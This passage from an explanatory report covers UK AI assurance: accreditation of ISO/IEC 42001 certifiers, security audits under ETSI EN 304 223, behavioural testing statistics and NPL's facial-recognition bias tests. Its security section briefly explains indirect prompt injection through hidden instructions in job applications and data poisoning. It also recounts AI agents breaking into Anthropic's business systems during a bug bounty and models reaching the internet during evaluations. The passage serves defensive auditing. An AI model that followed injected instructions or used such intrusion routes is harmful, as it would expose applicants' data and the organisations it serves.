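Clients also have less freedom over scope than ISO/IEC 42001 alone might seem to allow, because the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Pennine can leave out a separate product that scores interviews, but would struggle to justify leaving out data preparation for Pennine Rank.

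The body must also have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, so certifying a large AI developer requires much more cover than certifying Pennine. The insurance covers damage that results from a client's failure to meet its organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, but not product liability.

### UKAS's AI programme

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, and in 2024 UKAS invited certification bodies to express an interest in accreditation. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reported that UKAS had six applications by July 2024. UKAS still had to decide what its assessors should know, how to assess the applicants and how to define the scope of an AI accreditation. It planned to begin the assessments that autumn, but warned that unfinished work on ISO/IEC 42006 might affect the timing.

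UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest*, which closed on 30 June 2025, required applicants to state how many unaccredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates they had already issued, and in which countries. UKAS evidently expected that some bodies had started selling certificates before they were accredited to do so. It also asked for sample certificates to help it develop its approach to scope.

By September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to finishing the accreditation process. UKAS named them as Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Twelve more had applications in progress. UKAS had also set up a technical advisory committee and hired specialists under contract.

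BSI was the first to be accredited. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported the accreditation on 25 November, about 16 months after UKAS announced its first six applications. UKAS said it had assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during and after the pilot.

ISOQAR had also gained accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). LRQA has announced that it is accredited too, which brings the total to at least three of the original seven. None of the seven was under an imposed sanction on 26 October 2026.

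UKAS has ended the pilot. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* states that applications remain open and that its ordinary operations team manages the assessments. Buyers can look up accredited bodies by category on UKAS's website, but they should also open the schedule, because a company's name alone can mislead. In February 2026, for example, NQA resigned one of its accreditations for certifying management systems. But one company can hold several accreditations under different reference numbers, so the resignation does not show that NQA has left the field.

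During the pilot, UKAS worked out its approach alongside the firms it was going to judge, which was awkward. ISOQAR advertised that it had helped refine the process early on. UKAS could hardly have learned to assess AI audits without watching some, and the main requirements came from international standards that no single applicant controlled. Even so, the first group of applicants had more say than later ones in how UKAS applied those requirements.

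### Recognition abroad

BSI now holds accreditation for AI certification from bodies in three countries. It already had accreditation from the Dutch body, the Raad voor Accreditatie, when it announced its accreditation from UKAS. BSI (2026) announced the third in March, from the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the US.

One accreditation should in principle be enough, because accreditors in different countries recognise each other's work. UKAS takes part in a European recognition agreement and a worldwide one run by the Global Accreditation Cooperation. If the worldwide agreement covers the kind of accreditation involved, a British buyer has no technical reason to prefer a UKAS-accredited certificate to the one Anthropic obtained from Schellman under American accreditation. BSI nevertheless holds three accreditations, which suggests that some customers still prefer an accreditor they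 know.

Equivalence depends on accreditors requiring the same things. There is fairly good evidence that their written requirements match, since NABCB's checklist contains the same two standards that UKAS uses, and UKAS consulted its foreign counterparts during the pilot. It is harder to know whether NABCB and UKAS assessors would be equally strict about an auditor with a year's experience of AI.

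### Three routes to better assurance

UKAS's programme covers only one kind of AI assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered how to improve the whole market, where it found the quality of goods and services unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

The government compared three approaches. It could support the certification or registration of individual professionals, so that customers could check an auditor's qualifications. It could encourage certification of the processes that assurance firms use, such as a method for testing a model for bias. Or it could rely on accreditation of the firms. The comparison did not cover certification of AI products.

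The government chose to start with individuals. Demand was already growing, and BCS, the professional body for computing, had called for a register. The UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a professional standard for people in cybersecurity, also provided a model to copy. The government thought auditing might be a good first specialism because it was relatively mature. But it judged that even this route needed preparation, and that setting up a regulated professional body straight away could be premature.

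It opposed certifying processes partly because of cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not seek certification because of the expense. It also warned that a certificate could suggest agreement on the best method where none existed, and could discourage firms from updating their methods. Assurance firms often combine several processes to suit a client, so it would be hard to decide what to certify.

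The objection to accrediting firms was that their services vary too much for one set of requirements and there were few standards to accredit them against. The government thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible near-term option. It mentioned UKAS's pilot but described the scope of such efforts as limited.

### Was the market too immature?

The government's order of priority looks wrong if judged by speed. UKAS accredited BSI less than three months after the roadmap came out. Within a year, UKAS had accredited others and was treating AI as routine business, or nearly so. The consortium that was supposed to lay the foundations for a profession did not start work until June 2026.

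The government's reasoning is stronger on coverage. The accreditations of BSI, ISOQAR and LRQA all concern the certification of management systems against a single standard. They don't cover firms that test chatbots for bias or try to break into models, so customers of those firms have little more to judge them by than in 2025. Certification bodies are moving towards this kind of testing. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI's new schemes cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks. The schemes are a sign of demand for testing, but they don't settle the government's doubt about whether there is enough agreement on methods for a certificate to mean much.

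The routes also overlap more than the roadmap suggests. When the government wrote it, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. PECB (2026), a certification body for professionals, has since announced that UKAS accredited it in August to certify individual lead auditors and lead implementers for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation is under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. The first such certificates therefore came through accreditation, before the new profession had a code or a register.

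Individual certification can show that an auditor passed an assessment, but not whether her employer gave her enough time for the audit or sold advice to the same client, a weakness the government did not discuss at length. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers both problems because it applies to the firm. The best argument for certifying individuals first is that accredited firms can only do as many AI audits as their qualified auditors can handle.

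### What the £1 billion market includes

The UK government valued the AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it employed 12,500 people. The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it, so it is lower than their sales.

The AI assurance market is much broader than independent auditing. Most of its 524 companies are not assurance specialists, and the government acknowledges that third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. The roadmap also gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", so the number of companies depends on the definition. None of these figures shows how much companies spend on certificates.

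The forecast is even less certain. The government expects the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to wider AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. BCS reported that Sue Daley of techUK, a trade association, spoke at the consortium's launch of a possible sixfold increase over the next decade, which would produce a market about a third the size of the government's figure.

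### The skills an auditor needs

For the roadmap, the government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. According to the government's summary, the research found that auditors must be able to evaluate a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. In every role, they need to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical requirements, and the client's sector.

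People who audit governance need more soft skills, such as leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit mainly requires governance skills, so a certificate in that work would not show that someone can test a model.

The researchers found no clear and accessible way to become an AI auditor. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and few are of practical use. Courses in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and AI governance each teach some of the skills. Official descriptions of related occupations also include these skills, but do not mention AI audit or specify which combination an auditor needs.

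In-house training makes auditors harder to check, because if each firm teaches its own version of the job, customers cannot easily compare one firm's "AI auditor" with another's. ISO/IEC 42006 narrows the differences for management-system audits by setting minimum hours and years. The rest of the market has no equivalent.

### Building a profession

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium is supposed to fill that gap. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology convened it in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it and Emma McGuigan chairs it. BCS lists the other founding members as UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. An industry advisory group under techUK supports the consortium.

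The consortium's main tasks for the first year are to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering people who follow it, and a framework of the skills and knowledge that AI assurance requires. The framework is meant to draw on existing ones in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. Other groups are working on data standards, the information developers should give to assurance firms, and how the profession might grow. The consortium will also consider whether certification or registration suits the profession better, and how to treat people who do assurance inside their own companies.

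The consortium had made little visible progress by the autumn. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 28 September, described the code and the skills framework as under way, and still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems. Three months is a short time to write a professional code, so this is not a failure yet, but a quarter of the consortium's first year had passed.

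The code will be voluntary. BCS describes a professional register as a likely way for people to show that they follow it, and the code's effect will depend largely on that register. If the register can remove members for misconduct, customers will be able to check whether an auditor is in good standing. But an auditor who never joins, or who leaves before a complaint, could still sell the same services.

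## How the security of AI systems is audited

A security audit examines whether an outsider could copy Pennine Rank's ranking model or read the job applications stored with it. The auditor who examined Pennine's management system checked who had approved each release of Pennine Rank, but did not investigate either of those questions.

### What there is to protect

A leading AI developer's model weights are among the most valuable things a thief could take from it. Anyone with a full copy can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Few thieves would want Pennine's ranking model, but some might want its training data because it consists of hiring records about real people.

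Training data also needs protection against tampering. Data poisoning means adding malicious data to a training set so that the model behaves differently. The European standards organisation ETSI warns in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A developer that recorded where and when it obtained each item can at least check whether a reported attack affected its data.

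A system prompt gives a model its standing instructions, so someone who can edit Pennine's system prompt can change how the software treats applicants without altering the code or the weights. Logs of what users typed and what the model answered can also hold confidential material, but Pennine can't simply delete them because investigators would need them after an incident.

Many AI systems also connect to other software. Suppose Pennine adds an assistant that reads job applications from an employer's personnel system and books interviews in managers' calendars. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it may follow instructions hidden in a job application. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The harm this can do depends largely on what the assistant has permission to do.

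A company with a well-protected AI model could still be exposed through flaws in the software that connects the model to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the others still had no fix. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

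The rest of the supply chain includes bought-in models, open-source code, public datasets and cloud computers. ETSI has written a separate specification for the platforms used to train and run models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

Most of an AI security audit is still ordinary IT security work, such as checking passwords, software updates and access rights. The main difference is that some weaknesses are in what the model has learned, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining the model could create new problems. According to the ETSI standard, AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after a company has applied controls. Because the company can't remove the cause of such a weakness, an auditor who finds one may have to judge whether the company has limited the damage.

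### From a British code to a European standard

The main British document on the subject is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed it in close collaboration with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) (DSIT, 2025). The NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, describe the centre as the national technical authority on cyber security but not a regulator. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan for a code followed by a global standard.

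The code is voluntary, unlike the duties proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It applies to AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, so it exempts academics who build systems only for research. Firms that sell models or components without developing or deploying them are also unlikely to be covered.

The government submitted the code to ETSI, which turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The code and the European standard are almost identical, and both have 13 principles grouped into five phases of a system's life. The government has promised to update the code to mirror the standard.

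| Phase | Principle | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, system operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, system operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, system operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
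| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, system operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, system operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected parties | No group named, but mostly system operators |
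| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, system operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, system operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, system operators |

A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys it. A data custodian controls permissions for the data and maintains its integrity. One organisation can have several roles. Pennine is a developer, and if it also runs the software for its customers, it is a system operator too. The hospital trust would become a system operator if it built Pennine Rank into its own systems, and a data custodian if it supplied old hiring records for training. An auditor needs to settle these roles first, because otherwise each organisation can assume that the other is responsible for a task.

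The 13 principles are divided into 72 more specific provisions. In the ETSI standard, 49 provisions contain a requirement, marked by "shall", and 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should". Some of the recommendations cover important safeguards. For example, a system operator must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs. Developers must test a system's security before release, but the standard only recommends using independent testers. A company could therefore meet every requirement without any outsider testing its system.

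### Three provisions and the evidence for them

ETSI's standard sets out what organisations should do but does not list the evidence needed to show that each provision is met, so an auditor has to work out what to ask for. Three provisions illustrate how an auditor might do this at Pennine.

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires the developer and the operator to give an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risks. The auditor would ask for a list of everything the interview assistant can read or change, with a reason for each item. She would then compare the list with the live settings in the personnel system and the calendar, because the list may be out of date. She might also ask an engineer to log in to a test copy with the assistant's account and try to open a payroll record. If the record opens, the assistant has a permission it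 doesn't need.

Provision 5.2.1-1 requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how they connect to each other. Pennine's inventory should list every copy of the model, each training dataset, the system prompts, the supplier's language model and the accounts that link them. The auditor can pick items from the inventory and ask to see them, but this would only reveal listed assets that have disappeared. To find assets that Pennine forgot to list, she has to start from another source, such as cloud computing bills, software purchases or the list of applications that staff can sign in to. She might discover that Pennine is still paying for an old storage account that contains a copy of the hiring records.

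Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. An auditor could pick a past date and ask which prompt was in use, who had last changed it and why, and what tests followed. The auditor would also compare the current prompt with the latest log entry, because a difference would show that someone had changed the prompt without recording it.

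It is harder to say what she should do if Pennine has no such log, because the log is only recommended. But provision 5.1.2-3 requires developers to create an audit trail that covers the operation and management of prompts. Pennine would clearly fail that requirement if it had no record of its prompts, but auditors could reasonably disagree about whether it complied if it kept old versions without noting who changed them.

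### Can a company be certified against the standard?

A conformity test should reduce this kind of disagreement. ETSI's standard refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the companion as still in development, so the requirements were published before there was an agreed way to test them.

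Even with a published test method, a certification body would still have to offer a scheme based on it before anyone could get a certificate. Two firms could sell quite different assessments under the same name, so a buyer needs to know which of the 72 provisions the assessor checked and how.

An audit result can also go out of date when the system changes. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that are updated and retrained. It has published another specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuous assessment of conformity. This would suit Pennine, which releases a new version every month, at least for facts that a computer can check, such as whether the running prompt matches the approved one. Software probably could not judge whether a risk assessment was any good.

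### What the existing UK schemes cover

Companies that want a security check now mostly rely on schemes designed for IT in general.

| Scheme | What it checks | What it can miss in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certification | The management system for information security, within a scope the company defines | Whether the model resists manipulation, and anything outside the scope |
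| Cyber Essentials | Five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection | Training data, prompts and the model's behaviour |
| NCSC assured services | Whether a provider is fit to do a particular job, such as penetration testing or incident response | The security of any client's system, until the client hires the provider and sets the scope |
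| Accredited penetration testing | The defences of an agreed set of systems, through controlled attempts to get past them | The model, the connected tools and the suppliers, if the client leaves them out |

ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard most similar to the AI management standard, and its certification works in much the same way, with a statement of applicability and two audit stages. The current edition lists 93 controls, covering areas such as suppliers, cloud services, logging and secure development. None is specific to AI, but a company can apply them to AI by treating its weights and training data as information it must protect. A competent auditor would then examine who has access to the weights and data. However, Pennine could also get a certificate that covered its office network and customer records but left out the computers it uses to train its models.

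Cyber Essentials is a government-backed scheme that aims to stop common attacks. At the basic level, the company answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests by an assessor. The requirements are the same whether or not the company uses AI. Pennine could fail because its engineers' laptops had missed important updates, which would be useful to know because a thief could use an engineer's laptop to reach the model. A pass would not show whether the interview assistant had too many permissions.

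The NCSC's assured services work differently because the NCSC vets the provider. Under its CHECK scheme, for example, approved companies carry out penetration tests for government bodies and critical infrastructure. CREST, an industry body, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers, though it is not the national accreditation body. Both schemes help buyers avoid incompetent testers, but they were developed around networks and ordinary software. Neither CHECK approval nor CREST membership shows by itself that a team knows how to test a language model, so Pennine would need to ask about the testers' experience with similar systems.

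No combination of these schemes amounts to an assessment against the ETSI standard. Pennine could get fairly broad coverage by combining ISO/IEC 27001 for its information, ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI decisions and a penetration test that includes the assistant, but it would have to check for gaps between the three scopes itself.

### How a security test works

A penetration test begins with scoping, in which Pennine and the testers agree which systems to test, which accounts the testers will have and whether they will work on a live system or a copy. For an AI system, they should also record the model version, system prompt and connected tools, because changing any of these could change the result. The scope should specify what the testers must do if they come across real applicants' data, and who can stop the test.

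The testers then need written authorisation, because unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in the UK under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Pennine can authorise testing only of what it controls. This excludes its language-model supplier and the trust's personnel system, which may be the parts that most need testing. Some companies give standing permission by publishing a bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws as long as they follow its rules.

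Written limits on what a model may access during a test also need to be enforced technically. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during security evaluations. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that hosted the tests, knew about the mistake until additional monitoring revealed it. Someone should have tried to reach the internet from those machines before the evaluations began.

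After a test, the testers' report should describe each weakness, the evidence for it and how serious it is, as well as what they didn't test. Reports on AI systems also need to include the number of attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If a safeguard fails on 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

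Retesting is also more demanding than for ordinary software. When Pennine closes an open port, the tester can simply check it again, but when Pennine adjusts the assistant to ignore a hidden instruction, the tester also has to try other wordings of that instruction and confirm that the assistant still does its job. The ETSI standard recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests, but does not define how large an update must be to count as major.

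### The intrusion at Anthropic

The findings of a security test or audit can depend heavily on which systems it covers, as a case in October 2026 showed. Cathedral, an American security start-up working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that the *Washington Post* had reviewed. According to the draft, the agents exploited weaknesses in other companies' business software and found paths to sensitive information in less than 12 hours. This information included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The software suppliers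 have not been named.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

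Cathedral described the intrusion as a wake-up call for every company in America, because weaknesses in ordinary software could compromise the infrastructure of even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

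Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to present the facts in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI-driven cybersecurity, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. The 12-hour figure is also open to interpretation, because Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reading the report at the newspaper's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He called the risk from connected third-party applications a general one, but said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

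An auditor who examined only Claude and the computers that train and run it would have missed the route that Cathedral used. She could have found strong defences, and on Anthropic's account she would have been right, because the direct attempts failed and the weights stayed out of reach. The ETSI standard might not have corrected this, because its requirements concern AI models and systems. A company could argue that its sales software is neither, even though staff use the same accounts and messages to discuss unreleased models.

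It is also difficult to tell how well the separation between Anthropic's business systems and its model weights would have held. Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach the weights is reassuring, but if Cathedral really kept its access to a minimum, it may not have tried as hard to go further as a spy would. To test the separation, Anthropic would have to authorise someone to start from a compromised sales account and try to reach the weights.

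One remedy is to include in the audit's scope everything that could lead an intruder to the important assets. The auditor would start with the weights, the training data and the confidential plans, then trace which accounts and applications can reach each one. For a frontier developer, this could cover most of the company and would overlap with the company-wide audits that some people have proposed. It would also be expensive, so the auditor would have to stop somewhere. In a good report, the auditor states where the audit stopped and lists the connections between systems inside and outside its scope.

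Pennine faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Its support staff use another company's helpdesk service, and employers sometimes attach applicants' CVs to their questions. A security audit of Pennine Rank could easily leave out the helpdesk because it isn't part of the product. Pennine probably can't inspect the helpdesk company, but it can ask for that company's audit reports, delete old attachments and restrict what the helpdesk can access. If the trust wants to know whether its applicants' CVs are safe, it should ask Pennine for a list of every outside service that receives them and check which ones the audit covered.

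## How the behaviour of an AI system is tested independently

Auditors have now examined how Pennine manages its AI and how well the company protects it, but none has tested Pennine Rank on a job application. Pennine tests every version itself, using its own test cases and pass mark. To get an independent assessment, Pennine and the hospital trust agree on an outside laboratory, which designs the test.

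### From a question to a test

The question "Is Pennine Rank fair?" is too vague to test, so the laboratory first needs to know what the trust will use the software for and who it could harm. The trust plans to rank applicants for nursing jobs and interview the top fifth. Its main worry is that qualified applicants over 50 will miss out on interviews because of their age.

The laboratory then needs a measure that would reveal this harm. The measure behind Pennine's own 90% criterion, which compares how often older and younger applicants reach the top fifth, is better than overall accuracy. If one applicant in ten is over 50, the software could be wrong about half of them and still be right about 95% of all applicants. Everyone should agree on the pass mark before the test, because it is tempting to move it afterwards.

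The test applications should resemble the ones the trust will receive. A random sample of last year's nursing applications would be a good start. The laboratory could set the correct answers by asking senior nurses to judge the applicants' qualifications without seeing their ages. Past hiring decisions would not be a good guide, because the managers who made them may have been biased too.

The laboratory also needs a lot of applications. Suppose 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones reach the top fifth, a ratio of exactly Pennine's 90%. With 500 applicants in each group, that result would be compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about seven percentage points for older applicants to an advantage of about three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points, the laboratory would need about 6,000 applicants in each group. Few trusts have that many, so the laboratory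 might instead make two copies of each application that differ only in clues to the applicant's age, and compare their rankings. This takes far fewer applications because the qualifications in each pair are identical.

Age bias is only one of the things the trust might want to know about.

| Property | A possible test | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the rankings with senior nurses' own judgements | The nurses may disagree with each other |
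| Bias | Change only the clues to an applicant's age | Older applicants may also lose out through career patterns that the tester left unchanged |
| Robustness | Add spelling mistakes, change the layout or scan a printed copy | The tester may not think of the variations that matter |
| Harmful output | Try to make the interview assistant insult an applicant or reveal another's details | A more skilled or patient attacker might succeed |
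| Human oversight | Plant bad rankings and count how many recruiters correct them | Recruiters may check more carefully when they know it is a test |

As in a security test, the laboratory first records the exact configuration, and nobody changes it until the test is over. If the software cannot read an application, the laboratory still includes that application in the results, since leaving it out would make the product look better than it is. The laboratory should also keep the test set secret, or Pennine could tune the next version of the software to it.

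The laboratory should draw conclusions only about what it tested. It might report that version 12 met the 90% criterion on the trust's nursing applications from 2025, and give the margin of error. It could not extend that finding to version 13, to applications for porters' jobs or to another trust.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a tester may not see any. Suppose the laboratory runs 300 trials to check whether Pennine's interview assistant ever sends one applicant's details to another, and finds no failures.

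If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system fails none of *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%, so the result is consistent with nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

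| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the assistant may never fail at all. But to support a claim of at most one failure in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

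Even this bound is too low if the trials are related. Suppose the laboratory took 30 applications and reworded each one ten times to get its 300. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones and the bound rises to about 5%. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to only 30. The laboratory can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, because every trial had the same result, so it has to assume a value or use one from other tests.

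Unrepresentative trials can be more misleading. If a fifth of real applications are scanned documents and the test included none, the bound on the assistant's failure rate applies only to the other four-fifths. The assistant could pass every trial and still fail on every scan and some other applications, giving it an overall failure rate above 20%.

The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance. Someone who wants the assistant to leak data will search for wording that works and then use it repeatedly. Laboratories that test for harmful output therefore need to report how hard they tried to produce it, including the time, skills and access their testers had.

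### How NPL tested police facial recognition

NPL, the national measurement institute, has carried out some of the most detailed public tests of AI in Britain, on software that the police use to recognise faces. In retrospective facial recognition, police start with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and use software to look for similar faces among photographs of people who have been in custody. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs. Police search them around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of one test.

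For that test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL examined version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID because the database ran on that version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* put the current version at 5.9 and quoted Cognitec as claiming that upgrades had significantly reduced bias. NPL's results can't confirm or refute that claim, but they apply to the software that officers were using.

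NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera photographs, and selfies. To make a realistic set of images to search, NPL added about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white people and between men and women.

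NPL then ran 3,513 searches in which the database contained another photograph of the same volunteer, and 3,914 in which it did not. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it does not return a match. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the right person is not in the database, so NPL also measured errors at several thresholds.

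| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all volunteers | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

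At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. It was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for people over 41 (0.1%). A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software's success in finding the right person then varied by ethnicity, from 98% of searches for Asian volunteers to 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

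These percentages are less precise than they would be if the searches were independent, because each volunteer appears in many searches. NPL gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall false match rate of 2.7%, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would produce. The estimate is therefore only about as precise as one from 1,000 independent searches. For Black women, the standard error puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%.

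The widely reported finding that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women is even less reliable. White volunteers probably account for about 1,600 of the 3,914 searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one search. The ratio therefore seems to depend on a single false match, and one more could have halved it. The gap between white volunteers and the others is still well supported, since NPL found that chance would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

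A false match mainly affects the person in the database, who could become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture, so it matters whose pictures the police submit. NPL recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the pictures matched national arrest figures. Black women then made up 9% of the top false matches, compared with 37% when every group was equally common. NPL concluded that the mix of pictures can matter more than bias in the software. The bias was still present, though, because Black women were only 1% of those arrested, and Asian men were 7% of those arrested but 27% of the top false matches.

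NPL's test conditions were also easier than those in police work. Its pictures were generally sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often have to use CCTV images. The real database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike at any given threshold.

### What the police and the Home Office did with the results

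The Home Office received NPL's initial findings in March 2024, but its ministers did not learn of the bias until October, according to a parliamentary answer from the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents to reconstruct what the police did. Police chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the month after making it.

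It is unclear how many correct leads the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches only from 99% to 92%, so the three-quarters fall in police leads might mean that most of the lost leads were false. It might instead mean that blurred pictures get low scores even when the match is correct. Finding out would require testing the software on typical police pictures of people whose identity is already known.

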